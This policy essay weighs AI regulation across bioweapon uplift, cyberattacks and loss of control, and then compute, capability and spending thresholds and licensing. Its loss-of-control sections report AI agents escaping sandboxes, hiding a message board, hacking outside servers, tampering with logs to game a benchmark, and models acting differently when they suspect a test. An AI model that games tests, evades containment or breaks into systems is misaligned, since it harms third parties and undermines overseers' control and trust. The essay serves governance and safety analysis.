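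Judging by written scores alone, Amodei's forecast came true on time. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested what people could do in a laboratory with the models' help. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Between June and August 2025 the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to work out for themselves which materials they needed.

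Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered completion of the three central tasks as their main measure of success. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Chance alone could easily produce that difference.

Other results suggested that AI may have helped somewhat. In cell culture, the most basic of the central tasks, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

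With only nine people finishing the central tasks, the trial could not have detected even a doubling of the success rate. Detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent reliably would take roughly 400 people in each group. The result is therefore poor evidence that AI made no difference, but fairly good evidence that it did not make a huge one. In the earlier example of ten would-be attackers a year, a model that made success ten times as likely added about 9,000 expected deaths a year. One that made it 1.4 times as likely would add about 400, and even the top of the range would add only about 1,600. (This treats a whole attack like one laboratory task, which is crude, because small improvements at several stages would multiply.)

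Models that beat virologists on written tests helped novices little in the laboratory because a test question contains the facts needed to answer it, while a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it properly, judge whether the answer makes sense, and do the work by hand. The models gave the AI group usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave wrong answers on a harder task that depended on analysing genetic sequences. Participants with AI ordered their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like.

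Errors also accumulate. A model that answers 90 percent of questions correctly does very well on a test, but a person who needs ten correct answers in a row will get them only about 35 percent of the time. This calculation exaggerates the difficulty a little, because people can notice a failure and try again, as the participants could.

The trial used models from mid-2025, which are far behind those of December 2026. A newer model that made fewer mistakes might help considerably more. The participants were also beginners who had eight weeks. Hong and colleagues did not test whether a trained biologist who lacked one particular skill would gain more from a model or need it less.

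Amodei was right that models would acquire much of the missing written knowledge within two to three years. But his warning was early, because the best experiment from that period does not show that models enabled many more people to do the work, which is what would make an attack more likely. The absence of a large attack is weak evidence either way, because he forecast a capability and few people would try to use it.

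A rule on uses could have reached the companies that supply DNA, but not the attacker. Developers' safeguards slow attackers down but do not stop them. The AI Security Institute got around the safeguards of every model it tested, although finding a general method took its testers several hours on a newer generation of model and minutes on an older one.

### Cyberattacks

The 2023 warnings about cyberattacks were vaguer. Marcus wanted somebody to examine the security risks of programs like Auto-GPT before their release, but nobody at the May hearing forecast what models could do by a given year. As late as 2024, Kapoor and colleagues thought open models added little to the danger from automated searches for software weaknesses.

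By 2026, frontier models were good at finding and exploiting such weaknesses. OpenAI uses a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had between them produced correct answers to 700 of the tasks by July. OpenAI concluded that its models could find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems if safeguards were inadequate, and expected many other models, including open ones, to catch up soon. The technology site Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic had limited access to its Mythos model to selected companies and non-profits because of the model's skill at exploiting flaws.

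Konstantinos Gkoutzis, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, complained in Xinhua's *News Analysis* (2026) that OpenAI is also advertising its models when it calls them dangerously capable. His criticism of the press releases is fair, but real break-ins are harder to dismiss as marketing. The UK institute, which sells nothing, also found rapid improvement in both attack and defence.

In October 2026, websites across the internet had to deal with this ability at once. About 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. Researchers found several bugs in it in 2024, but nobody fixed them because the researchers thought attackers could not exploit them. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, recounts how a team at the security company Calif later showed, with the help of AI, that attackers could. The team told the foundation that maintains PHP, which spent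 months quietly getting fixes to the largest web hosts before releasing them to everyone on 21 October. The press called the flaws PHP2Shell.

Attackers tried to exploit the PHP bug as soon as it was announced, and some had started earlier. Greig (2026) reported in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* that Amazon saw attempts from 17 October, four days before the announcement. The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts, and Japanese banks went offline. But Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no attempt that had succeeded by 22 October.

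Two security companies, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, reported successful attacks, then withdrew the claims. By the afternoon of 26 October there was no widespread exploitation and no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. All 35 confirmed break-ins were to decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately made easy to attack.

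Two days later, Dream, an Israeli security company, reported an attack with real victims. It said that an attacker with suspected links to China had taken control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea on 25 October. Three were in a network affiliated with the US government, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). Dream thought the attacker had used AI because of the style of the code and because the attacker's machines had Anthropic's coding tool installed, along with an attack program set up to use models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. This is reasonable evidence that AI helped, but it does not show how much the attacker could have done without it.

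Twenty-five servers is a small number compared with the millions that were exposed. Whittaker credited the secrecy before the release, and also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) was still asking whether security professionals had faced a real emergency or had overreacted. Both are probably true. The flaws might have done far more damage if the repairs had reached the big hosts a month later, and the people who took precautions could not have known how hard the attack would be.

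The episode also tests the two assumptions behind Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 finding. The first, that defenders would keep their advantage, held this time because they found the flaws first. The second, that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence, looks less secure now that AI can turn a bug nobody thought worth fixing into a danger to most of the web. After each such discovery, defenders must repair old software before attackers exploit it, and Whittaker expected the repairs to continue for some time.

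The warnings about capability were right, but the catastrophe that some people feared had not happened by late October. Rules on uses, or at least security duties on the organisations that run websites and hold data, can do much to reduce these risks. For example, the security research group Cisco Talos described hackers who used AI at many stages of intrusions into government, education and media organisations but got in through publicly disclosed flaws. Fixing those flaws promptly would have prevented many of the intrusions.

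Rules on deployers do not reach the hackers, and an American rule on models would cover only some of the developers whose models they use. In the attack that Dream described, a rule on models would have covered Anthropic but not the two Chinese developers. Model-based rules can therefore delay dangerous cyber abilities and help defenders prepare, but they are unlikely to keep those abilities from a hostile government for long.

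### Loss of human control

In 2023 this was the most speculative of the three risks. Stuart Russell told senators at the July hearing that AI was harder to understand and control than other powerful technologies, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*. Altman had proposed testing whether a model could copy itself and escape, and Andreessen called the fear that AI would turn on people a category error. The evidence was still thin at the end of 2025. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), an article by the law firm CMS, notes that the UK institute had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves or hide their abilities, though some could underperform on purpose when told to.

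This changed in the summer of 2026. In May, OpenAI began training several research models it did not intend to release. Many copies of a model, called agents, worked on separate tasks in closed test environments, and most were supposed to have no contact with one another or the internet. During training they found ways to contact both, and left messages for each other in a shared system that stored software. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people handling a related outage in July did not know what it meant. They rebuilt the system and restarted the tests.

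Within days the agents had restored their message board and got back onto the internet. They were looking for answers to ExploitGym, which they were supposed to solve by themselves. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into dozens of servers at Hugging Face, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, and the company connected its models to the Hugging Face break-in a day later. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, The Decoder reported.

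The agents did this to cheat, and OpenAI found no sign that anybody had directed them to. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93 percent came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up. Most already had the answer they needed, but they kept going, to no benefit, because they wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check how they had found it. One agent noted in its written reasoning that an attack on Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, but the attack still went ahead.

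OpenAI invited outsiders to check part of this account. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three investigators. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents worked out a cheat for the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and concentrated on that one week, according to their statement, quoted by the research blog beSpacific (2026). They could confirm what the agents did in July more firmly than how the behaviour had developed since May.

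The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them a Claude model broke into real systems, affecting three organisations. Each time, the model had been instructed to break into a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a mistake by Anthropic and its testing contractor had left it connected. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time of the report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

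The three models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that the systems belonged to a real company but continued, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, rejected the idea, and posted malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour. Only an unreleased research model stopped after deciding that its target was real, though it had already broken in. Anthropic thought the pattern might mean that newer models behave better, but warned against relying on it because the three accidents were not a controlled comparison.

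Anthropic regarded its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's aims differ from what its developer wants. That is a fair description of the false instructions and the open connection, but it fits Opus 4.7's conduct less well. A human security tester who realised that the target was a real company would be expected to stop and call someone, even if the exercise had been badly set up.

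Meta also confirmed in early August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. In a UK government evaluation of seven models that began on 25 July, Mythos 5 broke the rules 17 times and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so twice. The testers, who had removed some safety filters and allowed internet access to find the limits of the models' abilities, found no evidence of real-world harm, according to Xinhua. The AI Security Institute also described a test that a setup mistake had made impossible to solve. In trying to cheat, the model ran code on an outside service to reach the institute's own systems and set off a security alert.

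Andrew Soltan, a researcher at Oxford, told Xinhua that the break-ins happened only because developers had deliberately switched off safeguards, and that this was not AI "going rogue". He was right that the public versions had more protection. But developers will keep switching safeguards off, because they cannot otherwise measure what a model can do. OpenAI's agents had also begun to evade controls during training, well before the July tests.

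The 2023 warning that models might escape their developers' control was right in a limited form. The models did not pursue power for its own sake or try to harm anyone, and people shut them down once they understood what was happening. These events do not test the claim that AI could cause human extinction. They are strong evidence against Andreessen's claim that software cannot have goals in any sense that matters, because agents pursued an objective for days in a way no one had permitted.

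A rule on uses would not have applied to any of these break-ins, because they all happened during training or testing. Better security at Hugging Face might have limited the damage, but only the developers and their contractors could have kept the models contained. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and has since tightened its test environments and devoted much more computing power to monitoring its models. It chose these measures itself, and another developer could choose weaker ones.

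### Models that suspect a test

A test in a closed environment, or sandbox, is harder to interpret when a model's behavior depends on whether it thinks its surroundings are real. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, early in its run, reasoned that posting the malicious software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the date on the machines was in 2026, and posted the software.

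In that case, the model was less careful because it took the situation for a test. The opposite pattern would mislead examiners more, because a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test will look safer than it is.

An extreme example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 5 percent of the scenarios it does not identify as possible tests, and never in those it does. If it identifies 90 percent of the examiners' scenarios as possible tests, examiners who run 1,000 scenarios will see about five violations and may report a rate of 0.5 percent. In real work, where there are fewer signs of a test, the rate could be close to 5 percent.

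None of the summer's incidents shows a model behaving like this, and a model can suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would. But testers cannot easily tell whether that suspicion changed a model's behavior, because the model may not mention it in its reasoning.

Models' suspicion that they are being tested weakens the evidence on loss of control more than the evidence on biology or cyberattacks. A model that solves a hard hacking task has proved that it can, even if it suspects a test. A low score proves less, because the model could fail on purpose. But a sandbox test is meant to predict what a model will do when nobody is checking, and examiners have very little basis for that prediction if the model suspects a check in nearly every case. Developers and regulators then have to learn more from how models behave in use. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based partly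 on 25 expert interviews, the AI Security Institute treats monitoring during use and the investigation of incidents as parts of oversight alongside audits before release. OpenAI's agents were active on their message board for about two months before the company understood what they were doing.

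## Deciding which models a law covers

The break-ins of summer 2026 involved models from a few of the largest AI companies. Congress could hardly regulate those companies by name, because another developer might build next year's most capable model. Regulating everyone who trains a model would be too broad, since the law would then cover student projects. A model-based law therefore needs a coverage threshold, a measurable line above which a model or company is covered.

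An ideal measure for deciding which models a law covers would closely track how dangerous a model is, be easy to determine before training starts, and be hard to evade. No known measure meets all of these criteria. Since 2023, legislators and officials have set thresholds based on training compute, model capabilities, company revenue and research spending, often in combination.

### Training compute

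Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. Engineers estimate it with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Each parameter takes part in about six operations for every token: about two when the model predicts what comes next, and about four when the software works out how to correct the model's errors.

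Training a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^12 × 15 × 10^12, or 9 × 10^25, operations. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes an estimated 1.02 × 10^26. Biden's Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, so the developer would have had to report only the second version, although users would probably struggle to tell the two apart.

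According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so 10,000 of them would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations. The paper estimates that the computing for such a run would cost roughly $70 million, not counting staff or earlier experiments.

The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as genetic code. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so the general threshold would probably have missed them. Heim and Koessler were unsure that the lower threshold made sense. There was little research on whether more compute reliably makes such tools more capable, and at the prices they used, 10^23 operations cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories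 could afford. By July 2024 one biological model had probably crossed the lower threshold, while no developer had officially reported a general-purpose model above 10^26.

Trump later revoked the order, but state legislators and members of Congress kept its 10^26 threshold. By May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above it: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Anthropic's Mythos was not among the three, despite its skill at hacking. Either its training used less compute than the threshold, or outsiders could not tell how much it used, since leading developers mostly keep such figures private.

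*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 81 models would exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, and that 165 would exceed 10^25, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model belongs in its stricter tier. The public list had three models in mid-2026, so the forecast of 81 may prove too high. But even a third of that number would be a lot of work for an office as small as the EU's.

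### The dispute over compute

Heim and Koessler admit that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute has generally reduced a model's errors, fewer errors have generally meant more abilities, and more abilities can mean more danger, but these relationships are only approximate. They favour compute anyway because it is practical. A developer knows before training starts how much compute a model will use, and the company that rents out the chips can confirm the amount without seeing the model. A developer that cuts compute to stay below the threshold will also usually end up with a worse model.

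They would therefore use compute only as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeded the compute threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine which precautions the developer had to take. The EU already regulates online platforms in a similar way, with extra duties for those that have at least 45 million monthly users.

Hooker (2024), a computer scientist, made the main criticism of this idea in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker objected that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over any other number. Better data and training methods were also letting small models beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which had 180 billion.

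Falcon had more than 22 times as many parameters as Meta's small model but took only about five times the compute to train. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, using roughly 7 × 10^23 operations. Falcon's developer trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, using roughly 4 × 10^24 operations. Hooker's point still holds, because the better model used far less compute. But both models were well below either legal threshold, so the example does not show that a model with a hundredth of the frontier's compute can match the frontier.

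Hooker's complaint about measurement is harder to answer. Suppose the developer of the trillion-parameter model stops at 15 trillion tokens, then spends another 1.5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the software rewards success. This brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26. Heim and Koessler would count only the initial training, which keeps the model below the threshold, but the main federal bill of 2026 counts both stages and would put it above. Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder cases, such as training runs that fail and restart, or models that go on learning after release. A legislature could write a rule for each case, but every rule would give developers a new reason to arrange their training around it.

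How much a badly placed line matters depends on what the law requires. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if developers only have to register a model, the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. That is true for models covered by mistake, but a badly placed line could also leave a dangerous model unregistered. A law that could stop a release would need a much better way to decide which models it covers.

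### Newsom's veto

California's SB 1047 attached heavier duties to a compute threshold, including a duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a late amendment added that the compute must have cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a model trained with just over 10^26 operations would have cost too little to be covered. The sponsors wanted to exclude such models because critics had warned that falling prices would bring ever smaller companies under the law.

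Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. A large model would have faced strict standards even when it performed the most basic functions. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law covering only the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security.

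The objection about where a model is used repeats the case for use-based rules, which do not address stolen weights or models that do harm before release. The warning that small models can also be dangerous is sounder, but it is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left none covered by the bill.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Its lighter duties make a crude threshold easier to defend, but it takes no more account of the setting in which a model is used than SB 1047 did.

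### What a model can do

Altman told the senators in 2023 that he preferred a threshold based on capability, which is more directly related to the danger than compute is. Such a threshold would cover a small model that could help someone make a pathogen, but not a huge one that could only translate text.

If a law covers models based on their abilities, someone must test each model to find out whether the law requires testing. Abilities appear during training, and Heim and Koessler considered forecasts of them highly unreliable. A developer may therefore have been running a model for weeks with weak security before a test shows that the law covers it. Testing every model would avoid missing one, but it would be expensive. If developers trained 2,000 general-purpose models a year and a thorough test cost $500,000, testing them all would cost $1 billion. Testing only the 20 largest would cost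 $10 million, which is why Heim and Koessler use compute as the first filter.

Legislators would also have to choose how to test models. One of Altman's two examples was the ability to help create novel biological agents. Models that outscored virologists on written tests in 2025 gave beginners little measurable help in a laboratory, so whether a law covered them could have depended on which kind of test it used. Altman's other example, manipulating people's beliefs, is harder to test for, because advertisers also try to influence beliefs and no agreed score separates ordinary persuasion from the dangerous kind.

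Low scores are especially hard to trust because a model may fail on purpose, and even when it doesn't, a small change in the wording of a question can change the result. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings new legal duties.

The Trump administration nevertheless adopted a capability threshold in June 2026, but only for hacking. CSIS links the decision to Mythos, which had reportedly found thousands of flaws in major operating systems without human direction. The executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides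 whether a model is above a certain level and is therefore a "covered frontier model".

Keeping the tests secret stops developers from training their models on the questions, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it equally to rival companies. The order allows officials to share their assessments with developers where appropriate, so a company may learn its own result.

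The order makes the test voluntary and states expressly that it creates no mandatory licence. A developer can ask whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Officials could still test a model without its developer's help once it is public, but by then hackers could be using it too.

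The government may be applying more pressure than the order suggests. In August, ARI (2026) claimed that the administration was regularly blocking frontier model releases on unspecified criteria. ARI campaigns for binding rules, so it has an interest in making the present system look arbitrary. But CSIS also reports that on 12 June the government used export controls to deny anyone who was not a US citizen access to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. Developers can plan around a published threshold for the number of operations much more easily than around a decision like this.

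### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies, so officials would not have to classify each model first. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

They argue that AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. A drug that has left the factory seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A failure in one department of a bank can suddenly make all its products riskier, so regulators supervise the whole bank. AI companies also face risks that aren't tied to a particular model. An employee could sabotage the security systems, or a spy could steal a training method and use it to build a new model abroad.

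Two models can also be riskier together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company that has both a highly capable agent that knows nothing secret about biological threats and a much weaker model trained on secret data about them. Both might pass if tested separately. Supervising the company would also avoid arguments over whether an update makes a "new" model, which matter a great deal if each new model needs its own report.

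Legislators can follow spending more easily than training methods, and the list of companies that spend billions on AI changes slowly. But spending measures danger even less directly than compute does, since a company could spend $1 billion on a model that turned out to be mediocre.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which bases its coverage on both compute and company size. It has three tiers, and each includes the duties of the tiers below it. The bill counts money over the previous 36 months and includes that of affiliated companies.

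| Tier | Training compute | Revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | Same | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | Same | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Developers in the lowest tier must publish reports on their models. Those in the middle tier must also adopt a safety framework and undergo yearly audits, and those in the top tier must do all of this and undergo continuing assessment by a licensed outside body.

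An earlier draft, from June, used revenue to decide which developers to cover. It defined large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that even an ordinary frontier developer needed more than $50 million in revenue to meet the draft's definition. The draft would not have covered a well-funded laboratory with no customers, however powerful its model.

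The July bill closes only part of that gap. Suppose a laboratory has raised $3 billion, spent $2 billion of it on research and sold nothing. If it trains a model above 10^26 operations, it is a frontier developer, but without revenue it cannot be a large one. Ball and Ramakrishnan's version would cover it in full once its spending passed $1 billion in a year. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026) that tying coverage to large research investments would spare smaller innovators. A $1 billion minimum already does that, so the revenue condition mostly spares well-funded companies that have not started selling.

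The bill is also less company-based than its tiers suggest. It would not cover a company that spends $20 billion but has never begun to train a model above 10^26. Even in the top tier, the required safety framework applies only to models above that threshold, so a very large developer could leave a smaller research model out of it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and lists no later action.

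### Ways under the line

The table compares how four developments affect each kind of threshold. Some are ordinary technical progress, and others could be deliberate evasion.

| Development | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Revenue or spending threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Equally capable models slip below it | Holds if the tests keep up | Smaller companies catch up unseen |
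| More computation when a model runs | Misses it | Holds if testers allow as much as users would | Holds for large companies |
| Distillation | Counts only the small model's training | Holds if somebody tests the small model | Holds for a large company, misses an outsider |
| Splitting a company | Little effect | Little effect | Fails unless the law adds the parts together |

OpenAI demonstrated the importance of computation at run time in September 2024, when it introduced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering and does better on many tasks when given longer. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the smaller o1-mini was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold, although it beat many frontier models at writing code. Caputo (2025) explains that while progress came from ever larger training runs, regulators could identify the few companies that were scaling up and roughly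 predict what each run would produce. Regulators could lose these abilities as progress comes to depend more on computation at run time.

Adding run-time computation to the total would not solve the problem. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token it produces. Reasoning for a million tokens about one problem therefore takes about 2 × 10^17 operations, one five-hundred-millionth of the 10^26 threshold. That reasoning may let the model solve a problem it would otherwise fail, but it adds almost nothing to the total. Counting the computation used by all the model's customers would give a large number, but it would measure how widely the model is used.

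*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) concludes that run-time computation could make the whole approach unworkable, but adds that a model at GPT-4's level might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times as much computation without substantial further research. Heim and Koessler had expected improvements after initial training to stay modest enough that smaller models would not overtake much larger ones. Within months, o1-mini made that expectation look optimistic, at least for mathematics and code.

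Distillation means training a small model on a large model's outputs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that it can produce comparable abilities with substantially less compute. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens of a larger model's answers takes about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the 10^26 threshold. The FRONTIER Act's definition counts later fine-tuning but does not mention the compute that a larger model uses to generate training data.

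New York's legislators at one stage covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, then dropped the provision. CSIS thinks they probably realised that a rule naming one technique would not cover later ones. A rule that applies to large companies covers the distilled models they make themselves, but not a model that an outsider trains on a public chatbot's answers.

Splitting a company is the easiest of the four to prevent. A developer that spends $12 billion could divide the work among 13 subsidiaries so that each spent less than $1 billion. Banking and labour law already deal with such schemes by treating companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect that the few firms at the frontier would struggle to hide such a split.

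The FRONTIER Act adds affiliates' money together for this reason, but it defines affiliates as companies that control one another "through an intermediary" and does not mention direct control. A literal reading might exclude a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. The sponsors presumably did not intend this, and Congress could fix it by changing a few words.

### Moving the line

If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026. A regulator would have to lower the threshold to keep covering that ability. But the same progress, together with cheaper chips, lets more small developers reach any fixed threshold, which is an argument for raising it. Heim and Koessler add that risk also depends on society's defences. If banks and hospitals learn to withstand a certain level of hacking, a model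 that can hack at that level poses less risk than before.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. The official would have to consider advances in algorithms, which are the best reason to lower the compute threshold. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations proved dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

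Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts automatically, so that the law covered a top percentage of each year's models, ranked by several measures. This would keep attention on the frontier. But a rule for the top 5 percent would cover 20 models in a year with 400 releases and 100 in a year with 2,000, regardless of what those models could do. Once better models appeared, the rule would also stop covering new models that only matched last year's, even though these would be just as useful to a terrorist as last year's were.

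The EU keeps its fixed threshold but also lets officials designate a model below it. This power answers Newsom's worry about small, dangerous models better than a percentage would, and it leaves most small developers alone. Companies lose some certainty, and the power is useful only if the regulator has enough skilled staff to notice such a model before somebody misuses it.

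## Licences, pauses and bans

Most model-based rules let a developer go ahead as long as it tests, reports or takes care. Under a licensing rule, the developer may not train or release a covered model until the government gives permission. A pause stops all developers temporarily, while a ban does so permanently.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Altman and Graham called for a licensing agency in May 2023. A written proposal followed on 8 September, when Blumenthal and Hawley announced a framework for a US AI Act. Blumenthal called it a "tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint", according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling.

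The short framework that Senator Blumenthal's office published would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. It thus combined a model-based rule with a use-based one. It also went further than Altman by naming GPT-4, since he had told Hirono that licensing need not cover what models could do at the time.

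To get a licence, the developer of a successor to GPT-4 would have to register information about the model and maintain four programmes: risk management, testing before deployment, data governance, and reporting of harmful incidents. All four concern the company's procedures. The framework did not require the model itself to achieve any particular result, so a developer with excellent procedures might still get a licence for a dangerous model.

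The oversight body could audit "companies seeking licenses", but it is unclear whether it could keep auditing them once they had one. It is also unclear when a developer would need the licence. The condition about testing before deployment suggests a licence to release a model, but the duty to register fell on companies "developing" one, which suggests they would need the licence earlier. The difference matters a good deal because the break-ins of 2026 happened during training and testing.

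Graham had wanted an agency that could take licences away, but the framework listed no grounds for revocation, no procedure and no right of appeal. Since the licence depended on the four programmes, a company that abandoned them would presumably forfeit it. The omissions matter because officials will hesitate to revoke a model's licence if doing so shuts down products that thousands of businesses have built on it. The FDA had similar trouble with Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. A large trial found in 2019 that it did not work, but the agency took until 2023 to withdraw its approval. An AI regulator would also need smaller penalties, such as fines or an order to switch off one function.

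The framework would also have created a public database of models and incidents, let injured people sue, and set strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of 2023, but no licensing bill followed.

### What nuclear and drug regulators can measure

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a particular reactor at a particular site, and much of its review consists of checking numbers. For example, the metal tubes around the fuel must stay below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit after a loss of cooling water. There have been too few meltdowns to calculate their likelihood from past accidents, so engineers estimate it from the failure rates of parts. If a certain pipe breaks once in 100 years, and each of two backup pumps fails one time in 100, all three failures should occur together about once in a million years. The real calculation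 also has to allow for a flood or fire that disables both pumps. Engineers know roughly how often pumps fail because power stations have run them for decades.

Nobody can do this calculation for a general-purpose model, because its billions of weights don't have individual failure rates.

The FDA relies instead on trials in which companies give a drug to some patients and a placebo or another treatment to others, chosen at random, and compare the results. It therefore does not need to understand everything the drug does in the body. The drug is for a stated disease at a stated dose, and the pill on sale is chemically the same as the pill in the trial. A general-purpose model has no such stated purpose, so nearly everything people do with a chatbot is like off-label use, in which doctors legally prescribe a drug for a purpose other than the one it was approved for.

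An AI regulator could still try to count failures. If a model completes n trials without failing, its failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. To show a rate below one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million trials without a failure. At a rate of one in a million, a model that answers a billion requests a day would still fail about 1,000 times a day. The trials would also have to resemble real use, which is hard to arrange when models can detect that they are being tested.

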